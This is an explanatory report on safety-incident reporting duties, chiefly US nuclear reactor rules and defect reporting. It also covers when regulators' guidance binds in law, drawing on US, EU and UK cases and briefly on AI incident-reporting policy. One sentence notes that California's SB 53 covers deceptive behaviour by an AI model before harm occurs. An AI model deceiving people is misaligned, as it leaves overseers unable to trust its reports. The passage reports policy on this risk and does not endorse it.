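# Reportable safety incidents and the legal force of voluntary guidance

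## How a reporting duty works and who decides

Companies that run reactors, airlines, hospitals and other activities where a failure can kill people must generally report some of the things that go wrong to a public authority. A law or regulation describes the events that count, and the company checks each failure against that description, sometimes within a few hours. The result depends largely on whether the description requires actual harm or only the possibility of harm, and on whether one failure is enough.

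Suppose a nuclear power plant has two backup pumps in the same cooling system, and either can do the job alone. During a routine test, one fails to start. The other works, and nobody is hurt. Does the plant's operator have to report the failure to the regulator?

In the United States the answer is usually no, provided the failure was random and the second pump was ready to take over. Explaining why requires a few terms. The *operator* is the company that runs the plant and owes any report (US nuclear law uses the word "licensee"). An *incident*, under the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), is an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. An incident that could have caused harm but did not is a *near miss*. The pump failure fits that label awkwardly, because harm would have required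 a second failure and an emergency as well. A *defect* is a fault in a component or system, whether or not it has caused an event yet. If a worn bearing stopped the pump, the bearing was a defect well before the test, and the pump that still runs may have a similar one.

The *reporting threshold* is the condition an event must meet before the duty applies, and an event that meets it is a *reportable incident*. Operators often find the threshold hard to apply from the text of a rule alone, so regulators publish *guidance*, which explains how to understand or meet a duty but does not itself have the force of law. For US reactors, the main example is *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a 2013 manual by staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It works through dozens of cases, including a failed pump with another in standby.

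### From discovery to follow-up

A reporting decision starts with discovery. The binding rule on written reports, *Licensee event report system* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a reactor operator to report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff generally count from the day a technician sees the problem, even if an engineer reviews it only later. A companion rule requires telephone notice of more urgent events within one, four or eight hours, normally counted from the event itself. No deadline starts to run if nobody notices the event. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

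The operator then has to work out what happened and why. In the pump example, a cause that could also stop the second pump may change whether the failure must be reported. NRC staff accept either a documented engineering analysis or the judgment of one technically qualified person, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. They do not require a written record of that judgment, but they call it prudent to note who made it, when and on what basis. When a fault has gone unnoticed for a long time and takes substantial work to assess, the staff expect the operator to evaluate it at a pace that suits the safety stakes. They also expect the operator to act, including by making a report, once significant doubts arise about whether the equipment would work.

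After the evaluation, the operator classifies the event by comparing the findings with the criteria in the rules. If a criterion applies, it determines the deadline for the report. An informal conversation does not count as a report. Under the NRC manual, the operator must still report a reportable event after plant staff have discussed it with the NRC's resident inspector, or when NRC staff found the problem themselves. Some plant staff had believed otherwise.

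The written report itself has to contain a good deal. Under the rule in the eCFR, the operator must give:

- a narrative that an engineer who does not know the particular plant could follow
- the cause and failure mode of each failed component, if known, with its manufacturer and model
- the other equipment that could have done the same job
- planned corrective actions, and any similar earlier events at the plant that the operator knows of

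After an operator reports an event, the NRC may demand further information in writing if the event is unusually complex or significant. The operator may withdraw its report if it concludes that it was not required to report the event, and NRC staff ask it to give sound reasons. The NRC keeps a retracted telephone notice in its database along with the retraction, but deletes a cancelled written report.

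### The operator classifies first

One case in the NRC manual shows how the operator and the NRC decide whether an event is reportable. A breaker problem stopped both recirculation pumps at a boiling-water reactor, and the staff shut the reactor down by hand, as a written procedure required. The operator telephoned the NRC, then retracted the notice, believing that the event was not reportable. The rule exempts shutdowns that are part of a preplanned sequence, and the staff had followed a procedure. NRC staff looked at the event again and pointed out that the loss of the pumps had caused the shutdown, even though a procedure called for it. After some discussion, both sides agreed that the event was reportable.

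The staff could correct the operator because the operator had called to report the shutdown. If the operator had classified it as exempt from the start, the staff would have had no retraction to review. An inspector would probably have noticed a reactor shutting down anyway, but a pump failure during a routine test is much harder to notice. The regulator mostly learns about such events from what operators choose or are required to report.

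A report gives the regulator only the operator's version of events. The NRC posts some event reports that point to manufacturing defects on a page titled *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*. It warns there that the information comes from the operator and that the NRC has not verified that it amounts to a defect in the legal sense.

The wording of the threshold limits what the regulator can find out, and companies have exploited gaps in it. Wei and Heim describe a case in which the US car regulator had not made clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over. During investigations, the carmakers denied that defects existed, answered requests in confusing language and disputed that the problems concerned safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same problems investigators had raised.

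Even a fairly clear rule can leave a reporting gap if it exempts the wrong cases. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws. A thief cannot read encrypted data without the key, but companies also left breaches unreported when the thief had taken the key. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. That figure counts complaints rather than breaches, so it is indirect evidence of better security.

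Regulators can close some of these loopholes. A separate NRC rule requires operators to report, within two working days, information they have identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. Operators could try to avoid this duty by never identifying anything as significant. The Commission foresaw this and explained in 1987 that an operator's actions, such as taking steps to evaluate the information, may prove that it considered the matter significant. The NRC manual still includes this warning.

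Lawmakers writing the first definition of a reportable incident for a new industry face the same choice of wording. Sidhu and colleagues point out that, for AI, the EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers certain deceptive behaviour by a model before anyone is harmed.

### What the reports are for

The right reporting threshold depends on what the authority wants to do with the reports. It may want to respond to an emergency, learn from failures, or hold a company to account, and these purposes call for different thresholds.

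When the purpose of reporting is emergency response, the test is whether the event is urgent. Under the prompt-notification rule in the eCFR, a US reactor operator must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within eight hours at most, when a radioactively contaminated person has to go to an outside medical facility. The transport does not by itself require a written report 60 days later. Somebody may need to act that day, but other plants may have little to study. By the same logic, an event that needs no quick action should not require prompt notice. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to abolish all the non-emergency notices under that rule. The NRC instead proposed dropping only those that are not important to safety, need no prompt action from the agency, or concern matters it can track by other means.

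Reports meant for learning need a lower threshold and can be filed later. When a single cause disables two independent sets of safety equipment at a reactor (a *common-cause failure*), the operator must file a written report under a criterion that has no equivalent in the rules for telephone reports. The failure may not require an immediate response, but other plants could have the same fault. Harm is also a poor threshold for learning because it is rare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of those incidents. But if the threshold is too low, reports of doubtful use overwhelm the people who have to read them.

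An authority that wants accountability needs a threshold that companies can recognise in advance, because they may face a penalty for crossing it or for failing to report. Death, serious injury or the theft of customers' data provides such a threshold, and mandatory reporting mostly applies to severe harm. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Wei and Heim suggest that the prospect of reporting may have deterred unsafe practices, which would mean that the duty also affected companies that never had a breach to report.

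Learning and accountability are the hardest pair of goals to combine, since people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their own mistakes. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare, and suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems. The reactor rules partly combine the two. NRC staff use the reports to respond to emergencies, spot precursors of worse events and monitor performance, and having separate telephone and written channels reduces some of the conflict between the goals.

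### Mandatory and voluntary channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes between mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report the events that a regulation covers, usually to a government agency, and may face legal consequences if they do not. Under voluntary reporting, the agency or professional body that receives the reports encourages individuals and groups to submit them but does not require them to. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

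The operator with the failed pump can report it voluntarily even if no report is required. NRC staff encourage operators to report events that fall below the threshold but might matter for safety or interest other plants. They prefer the standard report form to a letter because the form contains the information their reviewers need.

Voluntary channels vary widely in how much they catch. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reporting in health care left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. Voluntary reporting has worked far better in aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, and has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim say the system has done well because NASA has no power over airlines and removes identifying details from the reports,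 and because the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use them for enforcement. They also credit the FAA with involving the industry while still designing the system.

That last feature may matter more than it seems. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system for reporting near misses on the railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral host were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

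They still matter to the person deciding whether to speak up. Fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people stay silent, according to the research Wei and Heim review, and it persists to some degree even in anonymous systems. It can also change which kinds of incident people report, so the record is biased as well as incomplete. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law shielded their reports from discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. They were stating an intention, and their actual behaviour might change less.

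Anonymity protects people who report, but investigators struggle to follow up an anonymous report, which makes it a weak basis for holding anyone responsible. Mandatory systems for companies mostly do without anonymity. A reactor operator's written report, for example, must name someone the NRC can telephone. Without anonymity, firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately document less, which leaves less for a regulator who later asks for more detail. Wei and Heim also cite evidence that fear of reprisal carries over into internal reporting when a government mandate requires named reports at a higher level. The technician who finds the dead pump still has to tell a supervisor, and by then the 60 days have already begun for any event that turns out to be reportable.

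## Telling binding rules from guidance

The staff who decide whether to report the failed pump may consult several texts: the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC's reporting regulation, the plant's licence, the NRC staff manual and perhaps a trade association's guide. The word "must" may appear in all of them, but only the Act, the regulation and the licence can each create a legal duty on its own. An operator who ignores the manual or the guide may still face consequences.

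| Text | Who issues it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Civil penalties, loss of the licence, prosecution for a wilful violation |
| Regulation | The regulator, using powers that the statute gives it | Much the same, since the statute makes the regulation enforceable |
| Licence condition | The regulator, for one plant | Much the same, but for that plant's operator only |
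| Regulator's guidance | Usually the regulator's staff | No violation by itself; the operator should be ready to show that it met the regulation in another way |
| Industry guidance | Trade associations and standards bodies | No penalty from the regulator unless a binding text adopts the guidance; a court may treat the departure as evidence of carelessness |

To decide whether an instruction in the manual is binding, the operator traces it to its source. The instruction should cite a regulation, and the operator checks whether the regulation's wording supports it. If it does, the regulation requires the operator to comply. If it does not, the operator checks the plant's licence, contracts and public commitments for a clause that adopts the manual. The operator can treat the instruction as advice only if there is no such clause.

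When two texts conflict, the one with higher legal authority usually prevails. A regulation cannot exceed the powers in the statute, and guidance cannot change a regulation. Licence conditions are a partial exception, because the NRC can write one that is stricter than the general regulation, and the operator then has to meet both. An operator needs a formal exemption to be excused from a regulation.

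The NRC's regulations also provide that only a written interpretation by its General Counsel binds the Commission, unless the Commission has specifically authorised someone else in writing. If an operator relies on the staff manual or a conversation with an inspector, the Commission may later reject that interpretation.

### How a US agency makes binding law

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how federal agencies make rules. To make a binding regulation, an agency must publish a proposal, invite public comment, consider the comments and publish the final text with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the text takes effect. Lawyers call this process *notice and comment* and the resulting regulation a *legislative rule*.

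The Act exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from the process. In an interpretive rule, the agency explains what it thinks an existing statute or regulation means. In a policy statement, it tells the public how it plans to use its discretion, such as which violations it will pursue first. The exemption lets agencies answer questions without waiting a year or more for a rulemaking. In return, the agency's interpretation does not carry the force of law, as the *Harvard Law Review* comment *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* explains.

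Agencies use the exemption heavily. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026) reports more than 73,000 federal guidance materials in the fall of 2020 and almost 110,000 by the summer of 2022. The foundation campaigns against the practice, and its count does not show how many of these documents contain requests to do anything new.

The leading case on the status of interpretive rules concerned overtime pay. In letters of 1999 and 2001, the Department of Labor said that mortgage-loan officers did not fall within an exemption from the overtime rules. It reversed itself in 2006, after issuing new regulations, then returned to its earlier position in 2010 without asking for comments. An association of mortgage lenders sued, relying on a doctrine of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies. Since 1997,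 that court had required notice and comment before an agency could change a settled interpretation of its own regulation.

The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). It reasoned that because an agency does not need notice and comment to issue an interpretive rule, it does not need notice and comment to revise one. The Court also repeated that interpretive rules "do not have the force and effect of law".

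An operator does not break the law merely by disagreeing with an agency's interpretation. But the agency can withdraw an interpretation that operators like as easily as it issued it, and a company that has built its procedures around one edition of a manual may get no formal warning before the next edition comes out.

### When guidance binds in practice

A document that lacks the force of law can still leave companies little choice but to follow it. In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed 19 pages of guidance on monitoring air pollution. Two Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials had signed the guidance, and the agency had posted it on its website in 1998.

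Under the Clean Air Act, large polluters need operating permits from state authorities. The EPA has 45 days to object to a permit, and if it objects, the state may not issue it. A 1992 EPA regulation required states to add periodic monitoring to a permit when the underlying emission standard contained none. In the 1998 guidance, the EPA also told state officials to review the monitoring that a standard already contained and to demand more if they found it inadequate. This mattered to the power companies that sued because, by their account, a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

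The EPA argued that no court could review the guidance because it was not binding, and cited the document's last paragraph, which said it was intended solely as guidance. This did not persuade the judges, because the EPA had put the same paragraph at the end of all its guidance since 1991 and the rest of the document consisted of orders. State officials, "with EPA's Guidance in hand", were already insisting on continuous monitors where the standard called only for a trained observer to look at the smoke.

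The court looked at what the agency did with the document. Guidance is binding for practical purposes, the judges held, if the agency:

- treats it as controlling in the field, or in the same way as a legislative rule
- bases enforcement actions on it
- leads companies or state authorities to believe that it will declare permits invalid unless they comply

The EPA had in effect amended its 1992 regulation without notice and comment, so the court set the guidance aside.

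Twenty years later, the same court reached the opposite result on another EPA document in *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Cir. 2020). The document recommended thresholds below which states could treat a new plant's pollution as too small to matter. Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that states would now approve plants that contributed to unlawful air pollution. The judges considered the guidance's actual legal effect, how the EPA described it, and whether the EPA had applied it as if it were binding. State authorities could ignore the thresholds or develop their own, and if they used the EPA's, they still had to justify each permit with evidence beyond the guidance itself. The court found that the guidance had no direct legal consequences and dismissed the case without deciding whether the EPA had read the statute correctly.

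Both documents carried a disclaimer, so a disclaimer does little to show whether guidance is binding. The cases differed in what someone risked by not following the guidance. In 1998 a state that refused risked an EPA objection and the company risked its permit, whereas in 2018 a state that refused risked nothing. An operator can apply the same test to its own regulator's manual by checking what happened to other operators who departed from it and could defend their reading of the regulation. US reactor operators and the NRC later disputed the agency's reporting manual on much the same grounds.

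The *Sierra Club* result also has a drawback for companies. If guidance has no legal consequences, a company usually cannot ask a court to review it in advance. It has to depart from the guidance, wait for the regulator to act, and then argue the point with a penalty at stake. Many would rather settle, which leaves the regulator's interpretation unchallenged and working much like a rule. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards*, companies have almost never tested the Department of Energy's interpretations of its appliance-efficiency statute in nearly five decades, partly because the department can offer large discounts to those that settle.

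### How much weight the agency's reading carries in court

If the operator departs from the guidance and the dispute reaches court, a judge has to decide what the regulation means. For decades, courts gave agencies a large advantage in such disputes. Under *Chevron* deference (named after a 1984 case), a court accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under *Auer* deference (named after a 1997 case), it accepted an agency's reading of its own unclear regulation.

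Reporting thresholds are mostly set in regulations, so *Auer* matters more to an operator than *Chevron*. The Supreme Court reconsidered *Auer* in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which a Vietnam veteran disputed the Department of Veterans Affairs' reading of one of its benefits regulations. The Court kept the doctrine but attached conditions. The justices split 5–4 on whether to overrule it and produced four competing opinions (Hammond and Walker 2025, *Stare Decisis and Administrability*).

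A judge must now try every ordinary method of interpretation before calling a regulation ambiguous. When real ambiguity remains, the judge can defer to the agency's reading only if it is one of the meanings the text leaves open, represents the agency's official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. A reading that the agency devised for the lawsuit or that takes companies by surprise does not qualify. Lower courts have not applied these conditions consistently.

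A staff manual might not meet the condition about an official position. A reactor operator could point out that the NRC reserves binding interpretations for its General Counsel. The NRC could answer that it publishes the manual, revises it with public comment and expects operators to use it. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which dealt with statutes, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement* (May and Myers, 2026) lists the overruling among the field's extraordinary recent changes. Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's explanation persuasive, especially on technical matters, and Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.

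*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, but it encouraged *Kisor*'s opponents. *Sixth Circuit Highlights Loper Bright's Impact on Other Deference Regimes*, from Americans for Prosperity Foundation, quotes a Sixth Circuit opinion that questions whether *Auer* deference "remains meaningful at all" without *Chevron*. The foundation is an advocacy group that hopes it does not. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States*, from the country's largest business lobby, asks the Supreme Court to overrule both *Auer* and *Kisor*. The case concerns whether judges must defer to the US Sentencing Commission's interpretation of its own guidelines. *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* (Buehler, October 2026) reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch feared a ruling for deference would undercut *Loper Bright*, while his colleagues seemed less worried.

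A company may wait a long time for the courts to rule, and the government may change its position first. In December 2021 the Department of Energy issued an interpretive rule about gas furnaces and water heaters, and in 2023 it relied on that rule to set standards that most traditional models could not meet. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in November 2025. In April 2026 the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the interpretation was wrong, and in June the Court sent the case back. By then, as Mondaq notes, the department was considering a new rulemaking.

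These cases give an operator's lawyers more arguments than they had ten years ago, but are much less useful to a shift supervisor with a four-hour deadline, who will probably follow the manual.

### The Justice Department's changing policy

The Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes and brings most of the government's civil cases in court. It has changed its policy on guidance with each administration since 2017.

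Attorney General Jeff Sessions restricted the Department of Justice's own guidance in November 2017. In January 2018 the department, in *Associate Attorney General Brand Announces End To Use of Civil Enforcement Authority*, barred its civil lawyers from using noncompliance with guidance to establish a violation of law. President Trump extended the approach across the government in October 2019 with two executive orders. One was *Promoting the Rule of Law Through Improved Agency Guidance Documents* (2019), published in the Federal Register. The other, according to the law firm Manatt's *Executive Orders Limit Agency Guidance*, barred agencies from treating a breach of guidance as a violation in itself. A year later the Department of Justice's *Processes and Procedures for Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents* (2020) turned the department's internal limits into regulations.

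President Biden revoked the executive orders in January 2021. That July, Attorney General Merrick Garland issued a memorandum rescinding the 2017 and 2018 policies as "overly restrictive" (Department of Justice, 2021). He wrote that they had discouraged useful guidance and caused side disputes in litigation. The memorandum let department lawyers cite guidance wherever lawful and appropriate. The department also removed its 2020 regulations, and two people commented, both in favour. The Department of Justice's *Processes and Procedures for Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents* (2025) made the removal final on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office.

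On February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's memorandum in the Department of Justice's *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025). She asked for a report within 30 days on ways to eliminate improper uses of guidance, but her memorandum did not restore the 2020 regulations. The Department still listed her memorandum as current in August 2026.

The Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for its lawyers, requires every enforcement action to rest on a statute or regulation in its section *Limitations on Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents*, updated in September 2026. Lawyers may not bring a case solely because a company failed to follow guidance, but they may use guidance as evidence in several ways.

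For an operator, the most important use of guidance in a prosecution is as evidence of knowledge. If a manual describes a legal duty and the operator's staff had read it, prosecutors may use that fact to show that the operator knew the law. In some circumstances they may also argue that deliberate indifference to the guidance shows deliberate indifference to the law behind it. They are not allowed to treat having read the guidance as an admission that it is correct. An operator that departs from a reporting manual has good reason to write down why it thinks the manual is wrong, because an unexplained departure looks more like indifference.

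Under both the 2018 ban and Garland's memorandum, guidance could not create a violation by itself, so policy has changed less than the list of rescissions suggests. The two differed over how freely the department's lawyers could cite guidance and how hard it should be for officials to issue it.

Operators also cannot rely on the policy to protect them, because the Department of Justice's *Introduction* to the manual states that the manual creates no enforceable rights. The manual governs only the Justice Department's own work. The NRC, for example, issues violations and civil penalties itself, and other agencies set their own policies. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) reinstated and expanded limits on guidance and enforcement that the Transportation Department had dropped in 2021.

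### Recommendations in the EU and approved codes in Britain

EU law ties a text's legal force to its name more strictly than US law does. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation directly binds everyone it covers. A directive binds member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. A decision binds those to whom it is addressed. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

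The Court of Justice gave recommendations a limited legal effect in *Grimaldi* (1989). Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, wanted compensation for a hand condition that he attributed to his work. Belgium's list of occupational diseases did not include the condition, so he relied on a European list that the Commission had recommended to member states. The court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national judges had to take them into consideration, particularly when they helped to interpret national laws that implemented them or when they supplemented binding European law.

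A Commission recommendation can affect the meaning of a company's existing duties without creating new ones. If the wording of a national reporting law is open to interpretation, a judge has to consider the recommendation but may reject it for good reasons.

EU courts also face guidance that binds in practice. Belgium asked them to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling, arguing that it was really a set of rules. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused to hear the challenge because the text was a genuine recommendation, but it accepted that parties could challenge a measure that was a recommendation only in name. The D.C. Circuit draws a similar line, and parties usually cannot challenge a true recommendation directly in either system.

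British health and safety law gives some codes considerably more force. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, can approve a code of practice under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, with a minister's consent. Under section 17 of the Act, failing to follow an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable. But if the prosecution in a criminal trial proves that an employer did not follow a relevant provision of the code, the court treats the corresponding breach of the law as proved unless the employer convinces the court that it complied in some other way.

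Under the HSE's approved code on legionella, the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a hotel with a cooling tower should assess the risk and have a written scheme to control it. If guests fall ill and the HSE prosecutes, a hotel without a scheme has to show that it controlled the risk just as well by other means. If the hotel had only ignored an ordinary HSE guidance leaflet, the prosecution would have to prove the breach in the normal way.

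No such provision applies to the NRC's reporting manual. To penalise an operator for not reporting the failed pump, the NRC has to show that the event met a criterion in the regulation. Under a rule like section 17, the NRC could point to a relevant passage of the manual that the operator had ignored, and the operator would have to prove that it had complied with the regulation anyway.

### How voluntary text becomes binding

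Section 17 is one of several ways voluntary guidance can acquire legal consequences. An operator has to check for the others too, because the guidance often contains no sign of them.

The most direct way to make voluntary guidance binding is incorporation by reference, in which a regulator names an outside document in a regulation and requires compliance with it. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) incorporates parts of the boiler and pressure vessel code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private body. Reactor operators must therefore follow that code's rules on inspecting pipes and welds, in the editions the NRC has named. A new edition does not bind them until the NRC amends its regulation, and the agency may add its own conditions.

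A regulator can also make voluntary guidance binding through a licence. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, NRC staff wrote guidance on fire protection. Operators drew up programmes to satisfy it, and the staff reviewed them. Many reactor licences now require the operator to carry out the approved programme. An operator that drops one of its earlier promises may therefore violate its licence, even if no regulation covers the point. In *Appalachian Power*, state permits made the EPA's monitoring guidance binding in the same way.

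Contracts and grants can make guidance binding without any regulator changing a rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards agency, publishes security recommendations for organisations that hold sensitive government information. A standard clause in defence contracts has required contractors to implement them and to report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had failed to meet security requirements in defence and space contracts, with no finding of liability. The Department of Justice explains in its manual that guidance matters in such cases because of the contract.

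Under *deemed compliance*, a legislature rewards companies that follow a named text by treating them as having met their legal duty, and leaves other companies to prove compliance in their own way. California's data-breach law contains an unusual version. A business that follows its own notification procedures after a breach counts as having met the law's notification requirements, provided that the procedures are part of a security policy and match the law's timing. The company's own document then determines much of what it has to do. EU product law has a weaker form, in which the authorities presume that a toy built to an officially listed standard meets the safety requirements the standard covers, but can still rebut that presumption.

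Voluntary guidance can serve as evidence of reasonable care in a lawsuit over negligence or professional misconduct. The Department of Justice gives the example of a doctor who prescribes more opioids than federal health guidelines recommend. Prosecutors may offer this as evidence that the prescriptions had no legitimate medical purpose, and the doctor may offer evidence that the guidelines do not reflect good practice.

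Following common practice does not always protect a company either. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the US east coast. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, and most tug owners did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. For the same reason, a court could hold an operator liable even if its decision followed an industry guide.

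Voluntary guidance can have legal consequences for a company that publicly promises to follow it. Google belonged to an advertising association whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that Google had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. It also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the association's code. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting liability.

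The size of that penalty depended on an order Google had accepted a year earlier, in which it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a broken promise often leads to an order first and a penalty only if the company breaks the order. The promise also has to be specific enough to be false, so a company that promises to report every safety failure within a week takes a larger legal risk than one that promises to take safety seriously. The codes AI companies have signed and the safety frameworks they have published raise the same question of whether breaking a voluntary promise counts as deception.

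### When following guidance protects the operator

Guidance can also limit what the regulator may do. In the United States, the principle of *fair notice*, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, prevents an agency from punishing a company for breaking a requirement that the company could not reasonably have identified.

The best-known case on regulatory penalties involved polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once common in electrical transformers. General Electric rinsed old transformers with solvent, distilled the dirty solvent to reuse most of it, and burned what remained. The EPA read its regulations as requiring the company to incinerate the whole mixture straight away, and fined it $25,000. *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), a summary in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, explains that the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading as reasonable but found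 that the agency had not given fair warning of it. The court therefore threw out the fine.

The judges asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the EPA's requirements with "ascertainable certainty" from the agency's regulations and other public statements. General Electric could not have, because the regulations were unclear and different parts of the EPA had read them differently.

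An operator that followed published guidance has a stronger claim than General Electric did, because the agency told it what to do. The Supreme Court considered a similar case in 1973, in which the government had prosecuted a Pennsylvania chemical company for discharging waste into a river. For years the Army Corps of Engineers had read the statute as covering only discharges that obstructed navigation. The justices accepted the government's broader reading, but held that the company should have been allowed to show that the Corps had misled it.

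Congress sometimes writes this protection into a statute. Employers who rely in good faith on certain written interpretations from the Department of Labor have a defence against claims for unpaid wages, even if the department later withdraws them. The Supreme Court mentioned this defence in *Perez* when lenders complained about the department's reversals.

The protection covers only what the guidance addresses, so an operator who applies an example about one failed pump to a different failure may lose it. An informal remark from an inspector counts for less than a published manual. Guidance can also defeat the defence. If the manual clearly describes an event as reportable and the regulation can be read that way, the operator will find it hard to argue that it had no warning.

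Fair notice also does not settle what the regulation means. Once the regulator announces a stricter reading, it can apply that reading to later events, subject to any challenge in court. An operator that decides not to report because of a passage in the guidance should keep a copy of the edition it used, with the date and the reasoning, since the agency may have replaced that edition by the time the decision is questioned.

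## Whether one failed component must be reported

Two sets of binding NRC regulations apply to the pump that failed its test. Part 21 covers defects in safety equipment, whether or not they have caused an event. Sections 50.72 and 50.73 cover events at a plant, and they usually exempt the failure of a single pump from reporting. The operator has to consider both, because a failure that is exempt under the event rules may still reveal a defect covered by Part 21.

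### Defects under Part 21

Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 created the duty to report defects and placed it on individuals, namely the directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, operate or supply parts for nuclear facilities. They must notify the NRC immediately once they have information that reasonably indicates a defect. The NRC can fine a director who knowingly fails to do so.

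Part 21 implements that section. Its text, the NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, relies on four definitions:

- A *basic component* is a part that the plant needs in order to contain the reactor coolant, shut the reactor down safely, or prevent or limit a serious accident.
- A *deviation* is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents.
- A *substantial safety hazard* is a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public.
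- A *defect* is, in the main case, a deviation in a delivered basic component that could create a substantial safety hazard.

This meaning of "defect" is narrower than the everyday one. There was probably no deviation if the pump's bearing wore out at the end of its expected life, but there was if the supplier used a softer steel than the order specified. Someone then has to evaluate how much harm the deviation could do. Part 21 also covers conditions that could contribute to a reactor exceeding one of its safety limits, even if the part matches the order.

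The evaluation concerns what the deviation could cause if left uncorrected. Replacing the bearing therefore does not settle whether the failure must be reported, since the supplier may have sold the same soft steel for other pumps.

### Events under sections 50.72 and 50.73

Section 50.72 lists the events that an operator must report by telephone, and section 50.73 lists those that need a written report. For a failed pump, the most important criterion in both sections concerns safety functions. Under the eCFR text of section 50.73, the operator must report any event or condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove the heat that the fuel still gives off afterwards, control radioactive releases, or limit the consequences of an accident.

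The next paragraph exempts an operator from reporting the failure of an individual component under this criterion if redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available to do the job. A backup pump that mechanics had taken apart for maintenance would not count as available.

The backup also has to belong to the same system. Some boiling-water reactors have a high-pressure injection system with only one *train*, a complete set of equipment that can do the system's job. Under the NRC manual, losing that train is reportable even though the plant has other systems that can cool the core.

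The cause of the failure, whether ordinary wear, a technician's mistake or a manufacturing flaw, makes no difference to this criterion. Part 21, by contrast, applies only when the fault meets its definition of a defect.

| | Part 21 | Sections 50.72 and 50.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard | Listed events and conditions, whatever their cause |
| Who must report | Directors and responsible officers of operators, builders and suppliers | The plant's operator |
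| One failed component | Reportable if a defect caused it | Exempt from the safety-function criterion if a backup in the same system was ready |
| Start of the deadline | Completion of the document that first identifies the deviation | Discovery, for written reports; normally the event itself, for telephone notices |
| Time allowed | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to inform a responsible officer, then 2 days for a first notice and 30 days for a written one | 1, 4 or 8 hours by telephone, depending on the event; 60 days for a written report |

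Under Part 21, if a company takes the full 60 days for its evaluation and five working days to inform the responsible officer, the NRC may get its first notice after about 69 days and the written one after about 97. A company that cannot finish its evaluation in 60 days must send an interim report by then. The count starts when the company completes a document identifying the problem, so a company that is slow to write it up delays the start.

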